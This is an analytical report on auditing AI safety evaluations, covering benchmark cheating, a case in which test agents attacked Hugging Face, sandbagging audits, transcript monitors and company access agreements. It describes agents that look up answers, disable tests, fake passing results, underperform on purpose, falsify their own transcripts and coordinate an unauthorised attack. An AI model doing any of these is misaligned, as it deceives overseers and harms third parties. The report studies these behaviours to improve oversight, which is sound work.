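Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to look for cheating in transcripts of tests it had already run. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it actually works. People then checked each successful case that the tool found.

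On Cybench, a set of puzzles from past hacking competitions, the models succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models must fix real bugs in open-source software, at least 0.1% of attempts succeeded because the model looked up a more recent version of the code, and 0.2% because it disabled the checks that its code was failing. Such successes were much more common, at 4.8% of attempts, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which a model must attack a server through one known weakness. Some models overwhelmed the server instead, and the automatic scorer counted that as a success.

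If CAISI marked those attempts as failures, the overall success rates would fall by the same number of percentage points. A drop of 0.3 points would hardly matter, but 4.8 points could matter a great deal on a hard test. If the models succeeded in 20% of attempts, for instance, nearly a quarter of their successes would be false.

The averages also hide differences between models. CAISI found that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, passed 5 of the 498 SWE-bench tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the bug. It found no such cases for the four other models it checked. On CVE-Bench, by contrast, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks were more at fault than any one model.

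Cheating at these rates is hard to find by sampling. If it occurs in 0.3% of transcripts, a reader must check about 1,000 random transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. CAISI therefore warns that spot checks may miss it. CAISI could search so widely only because it had kept the transcripts of tests it ran for other purposes. A company that deleted its transcripts after calculating the score could not search them again for a newly discovered kind of cheating.

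Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model in CAISI's Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, though it never worked. Failed guesses can properly be left out of an ability score, but they matter to any claim that a model follows the rules of its task. The evidence for or against that claim is in the transcripts of tasks the model failed.

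CAISI had also made a mistake by leaving the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a file that the agents could open, and some of them found it. CAISI had no commercial interest in a high score, so this was presumably an ordinary error of the kind a company's testers also make.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from their own safety tests and found refusals and faults in the tools the models used.

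### Faults in public benchmarks

In June 2023, a paper reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, had scored 100% on a set of questions from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. Its authors had put test questions and code online, and three MIT students refuted the claim within days. About 4% of the questions lacked information needed to answer them, which by itself made a perfect score suspect. Some prompts contained worked examples almost identical to the question. GPT-4 also marked its own answers against the official solutions, and the procedure kept trying new prompts until GPT-4 accepted an answer.

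The students could see most of this in the questions and code before reading many answers. If the authors had released only the answers, the students could not have seen the near-identical examples in the prompts. A useful record therefore has to include the full prompt and describe how the final answer was chosen.

Since then, people have found similar problems in tests of AI agents. Users of SWE-bench Verified reported that models could read a project's later history, including changes made after the bug appeared. Following up on this report, CAISI searched its own transcripts for the problem. The results were mostly reassuring, since Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later changes but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

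For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They used AI tools to search the logs and found that some agents had looked for the benchmark on a public website instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. They released the logs of all 21,730 runs so that other researchers could look for anything the first search had missed. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 115,000 per run, roughly the length of a novel.

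Later counts of cheating vary, partly because researchers divide by different totals. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an April 2026 audit which found that models had searched for published solutions or overwritten tests in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). CAISI's figure of 0.3% is a share of all attempts, including failed ones. If a fifth of those attempts were successful, its figure would be 1.5% of successes. The two groups also studied different runs, so the remaining gap is weak evidence of whether cheating is increasing.

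*Every Model Cheats* also describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built to expose the weakness of these tests. It scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. Although this was not normal use, it shows that an agent can get a perfect score from an automatic grader without fixing anything.

Companies submit their own results to Terminal-Bench, a public test in which agents work through a computer's command line. Its maintainers have removed or rescored several submissions. They report that OpenBlock, a company that makes coding agents, had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. They took the entry down, and the company apologised publicly. Another company, QuantFlow, had uploaded the test files along with its agent and claimed this was an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded solutions from the internet in several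 runs, which the maintainers rescored to zero.

Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every run that passes. An AI judge checks the transcripts for cheating, and companies can challenge its findings. This is an unusually clear example of an outside body refusing to accept a company's score without item-level records. The rule is well designed for a leaderboard, where companies want high scores, but reading only the passing runs will not reveal tasks that a capable agent fails unfairly.

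In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as instructions that were too restrictive and outside software that had changed since the test's release. When they corrected the faults and compared 19 agents, scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points, although the ranking hardly changed. This matters less for a leaderboard, which is mostly used to rank models, than for a test with a danger threshold, where 12 points could move a model from below the threshold to above it. An auditor of a dangerous-capability test should therefore ask first for the outputs from tasks the model failed.

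### OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

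The investigators could not have rerun the test instead of reading the records, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. The investigators could not query the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They began with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received another 200 or so transcripts, along with the board's full contents, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first report to OpenAI, they said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the records were and had little time to study them.

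OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which could miss agents that had planned or supported the attack less visibly. On their second visit, the investigators tested for this by taking a random sample of messages from the board, picking out the 15 that concerned the attack, and looking for the agents that had written them. They found only three in the transcripts they had. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. After repeating the exercise on about 300 messages, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

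The investigators had offered to publish using the smaller set, with a warning about its gaps. OpenAI at first accepted, because assembling the rest would take time, but later provided almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time a simple search had selected every transcript that showed contact with the main board during the period. When the investigators repeated their check with 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and believed they had identified the agent behind another six.

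The investigators could estimate how much was missing because the message board was a separate record of the same events. An ordinary safety test with isolated runs has no message board, though a billing record or a log of the runs launched might serve the same purpose.

The fuller set changed several conclusions. Most importantly, the investigators learned on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Their earlier search for deception had missed this. They found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small experiments and easy to recognise, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

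They also corrected their misunderstanding of how the agents had organised themselves. They had thought a label that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project stage, but it usually referred to one agent, which had assigned work to many of the others. With nearly all the transcripts, they could see who had written and read each message, and so reconstruct the order of events.

The investigators concluded, largely from the agents' reasoning, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. A list of actions would not have shown that reasoning. The investigators also found that no agent had tried to warn a human and that only three to six had considered it. Confirming that something never happened requires nearly complete records, because with only 30% of the activity, any exceptions might easily have been in the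 other 70%.

Even in the final set, most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. They also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a check. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading, and the investigators sometimes had to trust summaries they could not verify.

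The falsified passages raise the problem that an AI agent can sometimes alter the evidence of its own behaviour, even when the company is entirely honest. Medical reanalysts seldom face this problem, because when a patient's record is fabricated, someone other than the patient has done it. METR argued in October 2026 that, because of this risk, companies should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security.

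### How rarely outsiders have read a company's outputs

Only two of these cases clearly involve outsiders reading a company's records. In one, a leaderboard's organisers checked entries from companies that build agents. In the other, OpenAI invited three researchers to study an incident that was already public. Neither group checked a safety score that a leading AI company had published. Confidentiality agreements may keep other cases private, but there is no well-known example of an outsider obtaining the full outputs behind such a score and confirming or overturning it.

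METR has come closest to doing this regularly. Since October 2025, it has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in whole or in part. A reviewer can find weak reasoning or missing evidence in a report, but may take a test score at face value unless they also read the answers behind it.

The lack of overturned results is therefore very weak evidence that the companies' results are sound. Naudet and colleagues could reproduce only the trials whose data they could get, so they couldn't tell whether the results of the other 20 would hold up. Nearly all of the leading companies' safety tests are like those 20 trials, because outsiders can't get the outputs needed to check them.

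The faults that evaluators found in their own tests are better evidence, though indirect. METR, CAISI and the UK institute all found problems that were not apparent from the scores. Companies test similar models with similar tools, so it would be surprising if their tests had no such problems. But companies also read their own transcripts, and they may well catch most of the faults before publication. OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for cheating, refusals and broken tasks in every assessment. The size of the remaining problem is unknown, and the evaluators' cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because evaluators choose which corrections to write about.

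Companies may also issue fewer invitations if investigators are too critical. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this risk affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. A company with something to hide could invite no one. The few companies whose records outsiders do read will therefore disproportionately be those that expect to look reasonably good, or that have already had an incident too public to ignore.

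## Experiments on how well reviewers find problems in outputs

An outsider who gets a company's records may still miss problems in them. Experiments can measure how often this happens because the researchers planted or labelled the faults beforehand, whereas in real cases nobody knows which faults the reviewers overlooked.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains models with hidden problems, and another team tries to find the problems without knowing how the models were trained. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues asked teams to find a hidden objective in a language model. Such games test what people can learn from a model, its inner workings or its training data, but not whether it helps to read the saved outputs of a company's own evaluations.

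In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) took up the idea at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and widened the auditors' access partway through. The "red team" trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed at full ability but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or using many double negatives.

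The "blue team" received the five models and their test results. For the first 160 hours, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest models, largely because their odd behavior looked suspicious in the transcripts. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, transcripts and prompting had mostly been enough to classify the models.

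The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. The sandbagger it had missed scored much higher after training on a single correct answer, which revealed the sandbagging. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, and it could have done as well by labeling all five as sandbaggers.

The change from one to two is very weak evidence that wider access helps, because there was only one blue team and it also had more time with the same models. The result for the missed sandbagger is more informative. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which left little to find in the transcripts, and training exposed the missed sandbagger after 160 hours of other methods had failed to.

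### Planted flaws in full research records

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find deliberate flaws in research records. A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then repeated nine of them with flaws meant to change the main conclusion, including three that were repeated twice. This produced 22 records, which 25 auditors examined in 104 audits. The auditors had the final report, the code, the results and a log of the work. They could also use AI assistants and run experiments, but had 90 minutes of their own time for each record.

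The auditors gave each record a probability of sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues scored the auditors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged record gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The auditors scored 0.59, which was not significantly better than guessing. If a rating of 54% or higher counted as an accusation, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged records and accused 31% of the honest ones. With a threshold of 30%, they would have caught 82% of the sabotaged records but accused 73% of the honest ones.

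The auditors fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws they encountered. Finding one flaw didn't lead them to the rest. In one record, four of the five auditors fully identified a major flaw, but none noticed the other two major ones. Adding a second auditor raised the average score from 22% to 34%, with half marks for a partial diagnosis and assuming someone could tell the right diagnoses from the wrong ones.

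The best AI models probably did better than the human auditors, even though the models could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the flaws. The auditors also had AI help, but only from models released by June 2026, so this was partly a comparison between newer and older models.

These results probably understate how well auditors would do in an ordinary audit. The saboteur was an expert who already knew the honest result and had unlimited time to think. The auditors also had to tell sabotage from honest mistakes, which matters less when checking whether a safety claim is sound, since a flaw that changes the result is a problem either way. The 17% is therefore more relevant than the 0.59. It is still so low that one auditor finding no problems in 90 minutes should provide little reassurance.

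### How accurately AI models review transcripts

To test AI reviewers, which it calls monitors, METR (2025) assembled MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. It measured the monitors only on the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed. It allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would produce about as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

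Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain reward hacking. A monitor with those error rates would flag about 9 of them, along with about 50 transcripts that contain none. A person could then find most of the cases by reading about 60 transcripts, while a random sample of 60 would contain less than one case on average. An auditor with a good monitor therefore gains far more from the complete set than from a small sample.

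Problems in real transcripts may be harder to find. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, and it produced its sandbagging examples mostly by telling a model to underperform, which often made them obvious. The monitors also made some strange mistakes. In one run, an agent tampered with the clock so that its program seemed a thousand times faster. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero, with the explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

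Accuracy depends heavily on which model does the reviewing. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 5,000 prompts and responses from six public datasets. At the same cutoff, one model wrongly flagged 2% of the clean responses and another 35%. The four strongest models with results for every dataset caught 25 to 28 percentage points less of the reward hacking in the two datasets of multi-step agent transcripts (one of them MALT) than in the other four. The study also left out anything longer than 32,000 tokens. The agent runs that Kapoor and Stroebl collected averaged about 115,000 tokens, so we may learn little from these figures about the transcripts an auditor most needs help with.

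Inspect Scout, from AISI, and Docent, from the research group Transluce, help people search transcripts and run AI reviewers over many at once. Neither tool has a single accuracy figure, because accuracy depends on the model reading the transcripts and the question it is asked. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, used Scout to look for refusals in a hacking test. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few, but other refusals contained no obvious keyword.

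AISI advises users to check some of a tool's findings against human labels, and to use several labellers when the question is a matter of judgement. An auditor would have to repeat this check for each new kind of fault.

### Whether reviewers agree with each other

Researchers usually judge AI reviewers against human labels, but people often disagree with each other. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics looked for major errors in 40 data analyses, with three reviewers per analysis. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. An AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses.

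Agreement also depends on what the reviewers have to decide. The three AI judges in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) agreed fairly well on whether a model had behaved badly, with agreement scores of 0.63 to 0.75 on a similar scale. On whether the test scenario was realistic, their scores were between −0.04 and 0.15, close to what guessing would produce. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that two human annotators agreed least on whether an agent had followed its policy. On that question, a rule that called every case compliant matched the human labels about 69% of the time, and none of the four automatic evaluators matched them more often.

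Some disagreements are only about how a rule is worded. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person used Docent to check AI judges on 30 transcripts without seeing the judges' verdicts. All three disagreements were over cases where the agent had edited a comment or a document but no working code. The written rule counted any edit, so the person had misapplied it and the AI judges were correct.

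High agreement can also mislead. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a researcher checked an automatic detector that decided whether an agent had actually verified its work. The researcher judged that the agent had not done so in 75 of 81 transcripts, so a detector that always answered no would have agreed 93% of the time. The real detector's agreement beyond chance was only 0.29. The researcher could also see the automatic labels while reviewing, and confirmed all of them in one step for 67 of 90 transcripts. Auditors should regrade a company's outputs without seeing the company's grades.

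### Item response theory

An auditor can also look for trouble in the marks alone. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, treats the chance of passing a question as the result of the test-taker's ability θ, the question's difficulty b, and its discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose a model with an ability of 1 answers an easy question (difficulty −1) and a hard one (difficulty 2), both with a discrimination of 1.5. It has a 95% chance of getting the easy question right and an 18% chance of getting the hard one right. It is therefore about 90 times as likely to get only the easy one right as only the hard one, although both outcomes give a score of one out of two. A "person-fit" statistic measures how improbable the whole pattern of answers is for a test-taker of that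 ability.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 192 models and eight public safety tests with about 5,000 questions. "Ability" here means doing what the test rewards, which on most of the tests is refusing a harmful request. To imitate a model that behaves well only when observed, the researchers told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. They call this sandbagging, though the model is hiding a willingness to help with harm rather than a skill.

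The person-fit test, set to flag 10% of the genuine models, caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every question, because such a model looks just like a safer one. With a test of 40 questions, comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two methods caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run, though using both presumably adds false alarms.

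The method can also reveal when a company tests one model and serves another under the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried 16 models again and compared their answers to 500 questions with stored ones. They correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. Ability scores alone would sometimes have missed a change of model. Of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models, 41 had ability scores too similar for a 40-question test to separate on any of the eight benchmarks. Yet half of those pairs differed on at least 1,052 individual questions, so an auditor with the item-level marks would almost certainly be able to distinguish them.

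These checks can be done without dangerous text, but they need results from many models, which a confidential virology test is unlikely to have. The models in the experiment were also following a simple instruction to be cautious. A model trained to evade the checks might change its answers in a more plausible pattern, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not claim that the checks would catch it.

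*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes another test that uses only the sequence of results, but so far its support comes from theory and simulations.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Transcripts can be easier to judge when they include the model's reasoning. METR found that hiding the reasoning from its monitors barely affected how well they caught reward hacking, which usually shows in the code the model writes. Hiding it did make sandbagging harder to catch, because the plan may appear only in the reasoning. For reward hacking, Quan and colleagues found that removing the reasoning raised one small reviewer's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 but lowered another's from 0.98 to 0.95.

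AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and they are better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that they still struggle to do so over very long stretches of reasoning, and that the tests don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

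An agreement that gives auditors a model's reasoning may therefore be less useful in a few years than it is today, even if the company honours it. The record of what the model did should stay useful for longer, at least for finding grading errors and the cruder kinds of cheating. Without the reasoning, it will be harder to establish why a model acted as it did. Wijk and colleagues relied largely on the reasoning for this in the Hugging Face case.

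### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether auditors judge a safety claim more accurately with item-level outputs than with the scores alone. Shenoy and colleagues gave every auditor the full record, and Taylor and colleagues' blue team had access to the models themselves. No published experiment appears to have compared the two conditions directly. The closest evidence is probably from medicine, where Carlisle found false data far more often once his journal routinely asked for spreadsheets. But he was the only reader, and he knew which trials had come with data.

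Data for such an experiment are also scarce. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claimed a compressed model performed as well as the original. None had released the item-level results that an outsider would need to rerun the comparison, although the file for a typical test would be only a few megabytes.

Giving auditors more outputs could lead to more false accusations as well as more true ones. The blue team accused three honest models partly because of what it read in their transcripts, and an auditor with thousands of outputs will almost always find something odd.

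A useful experiment might start with 40 evaluations, each supporting a claim such as "this model is below the threshold". Specialists with plenty of time would first establish whether each claim was right. About half the evaluations would be sound, and the rest would contain faults like those found in practice, such as miscounted refusals, lenient graders and broken tools. The researchers would then randomly assign auditors to receive the company's report alone, the report with a few outputs chosen by the company, or the report with every output and a tool for searching them. All the auditors would have the same amount of time. The researchers would mainly measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, and would count false accusations separately.

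The choice of faults would largely decide the result. If every fault were visible only in the transcripts, auditors with the report alone could not find any of them, and the experiment would prove nothing. A careful reader should therefore be able to spot some of the faults in the report, ideally about the same proportion as in real evaluations, though nobody knows that proportion yet. It would also be worth including auditors who get the report and access to the model but no saved outputs, since a company might offer that instead.

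If full access raised the share of correct verdicts from 60% to 80%, about 80 audits with the outputs and 80 without would probably be enough to detect the difference, though somewhat more would be needed if each auditor did several. At 90 minutes each, the 160 audits would take 240 hours, the same amount of time Taylor and colleagues allowed their blue team for five models. Preparing the 40 evaluations would take much longer.

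## What AI companies now show outside evaluators

Auditors depend on companies to share their full outputs, and companies still rarely do. Outsiders who test a model for its developer mostly receive the model and ask it their own questions. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked AI companies whether outsiders had tested a particular model before release. OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes and three private testers, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said they had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates.

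The answer shows what companies usually mean by outside evaluation. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams "apply their own methods" to reach a conclusion about a particular ability. Because the question was about testing, the answer doesn't show whether system cards include sample outputs or grading rules.

A tester with fairly good access gets somewhat more than the model itself. For its review of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also shared some benchmark scores and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR's list of what it received includes no transcripts from OpenAI's own tests.

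Even this access depends on the company's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR can also test a closed model after release without the developer's help, but it needs the developer's agreement to get a version without safeguards or to see the hidden reasoning.

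Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The Hugging Face attack began well before outsiders usually see a model. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo therefore wants assessors embedded in the company with the same access as an employee.

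### Sixteen answers behind one sentence

At least once, METR has checked the material behind a company's summary and found a counting error. The summary described a staff survey rather than a model test, but it posed the same problem as an aggregate score.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

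METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five of the 16 people had at first given an answer more worrying than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It later told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct summary was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

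One missing answer in 16 makes little difference to the risk. METR found a bigger problem when it read the questions. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who all thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same summary as fifteen who thought it was 1%.

The follow-up could also shift the result only toward reassurance. If some employees misread the question and gave answers that were too worrying, while others misread it and gave answers that were too reassuring, Anthropic's messages would have corrected only the first group. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

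METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report did not establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. An outside reviewer can therefore agree with a sound conclusion even when the company's evidence for it is weak, so readers who want to assess that evidence need to read more than the reviewer's conclusion.

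They also have to read the right version of the review. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey, so it published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed the correction. In the second, METR finds no fault with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it recommends the first (METR, 2026).

The exercise took about two months and covered 16 questionnaire answers. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication and a right to redact sensitive passages, but used neither.

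### The records in OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's newest agreements go further towards item-level access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI said that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work with its internal systems.

The arrangement closest to an audit of a company's own tests is OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, the non-profit lab behind the transcript-search tool Docent. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. They will assess how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They may read "a large number of transcripts" from past training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are its structured arguments that a model is safe enough. They can also query a handful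 of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the raw chain of thought.

Transluce has access to both the old transcripts and the models, so its staff can do two checks that outsiders can rarely combine. They can regrade a transcript that looks wrongly graded, and they can change a scenario that seems too easy to recognise as a test to see whether the model behaves differently.

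The agreement covers "select" evaluations, however, so Transluce will not see everything OpenAI ran. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason to agree to sensible requests, but it only helps with records that Transluce knows exist. The Hugging Face investigators could estimate how much was missing only because they could compare the transcripts with the message board. A list of every evaluation OpenAI ran on the models in question would let Transluce estimate how much it has not seen.

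METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In such a run, a model learns by attempting tasks and getting rewards for success. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR use versions of the model saved during the run and read transcripts from training and testing, along with records from the monitors that watch for misaligned behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Specifying the largest run leaves OpenAI little room to pick one without misbehaviour.

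Apollo has the most staff time of the assessors whose schedules are public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 24 person-months. The team will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. As Mowshowitz quotes the plan, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not cause it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

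The third claim is that something never happened, so confirming it requires nearly complete records. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo selected models, relevant training data and evaluation results, and the behaviour that its monitoring systems flagged. Flagged behaviour is useful for finding known problems, but not for finding what the monitors missed. Apollo will need at least a random sample of unflagged internal transcripts, or some other way to search them, before it can say much about internal use as a whole.

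Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and the arrangement is hard to see as an audit.

Companies now share chain of thought with assessors more freely than anything else. METR had the raw reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided raw reasoning for METR's study of their internal models in early 2026. The public gets much less of it. Lucas Sato of METR said that the material removed from one of its reports on an OpenAI model before publication included some longer extracts of reasoning. He said that none of the removals affected METR's conclusions, and he thought this kind of pre-publication review was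 reasonable. But readers would have needed those extracts to judge whether METR had interpreted the reasoning correctly.

### What companies can keep out of a report

An evaluator may read a great deal but be allowed to publish very little of it. Evaluators' agreements with AI companies differ more on publication than on access.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of their review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

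Companies had no right to approve a broader study that METR carried out earlier in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. The companies received a draft a week before publication, for information only.

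The companies had other ways to control the result. Any of them could leave the study without announcement until it had approved the non-public information about itself. If six companies had joined and the two with the most embarrassing results had left, the report would have named the same four companies. A company could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing detail highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

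The later agreements give the evaluator the right to disclose that something is missing. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are the clearest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

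Apollo also may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the findings. This rule is defensible because an employee may be wrong or may be describing only part of a project. But a company will presumably be less willing to confirm an embarrassing remark than a flattering one, so readers should pay attention to how often it declines.

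Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and it may disclose when OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most serious restriction in the pilots, because internal models can be more capable and less well guarded than released ones. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal model, and Transluce could not tell the public if it found similar behaviour in such a model.

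The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. An independent committee with the full findings is a real safeguard if its members have the time and expertise to question the company about them.

| Assessment | Company material the evaluators see | What the company can keep from the public |
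|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark scores, accounts of incidents, questionnaire answers | Any conclusion that depends on non-public information |
| METR on four companies | Non-public information about models' abilities, internal use and monitoring | Non-public details, or its own participation if it withdraws |
| METR at Anthropic | Data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and a private risk report | Non-public details |
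| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected training data, evaluation results and flagged behaviour | Confidential details, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | Non-public details, and all results about internal-only models |

Companies can also influence when the public hears about a problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because attackers can exploit a published flaw until it is fixed. This reasoning doesn't apply to a finding that a company misgraded its own test, because nobody could exploit that finding.

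### The evidence METR could not publish

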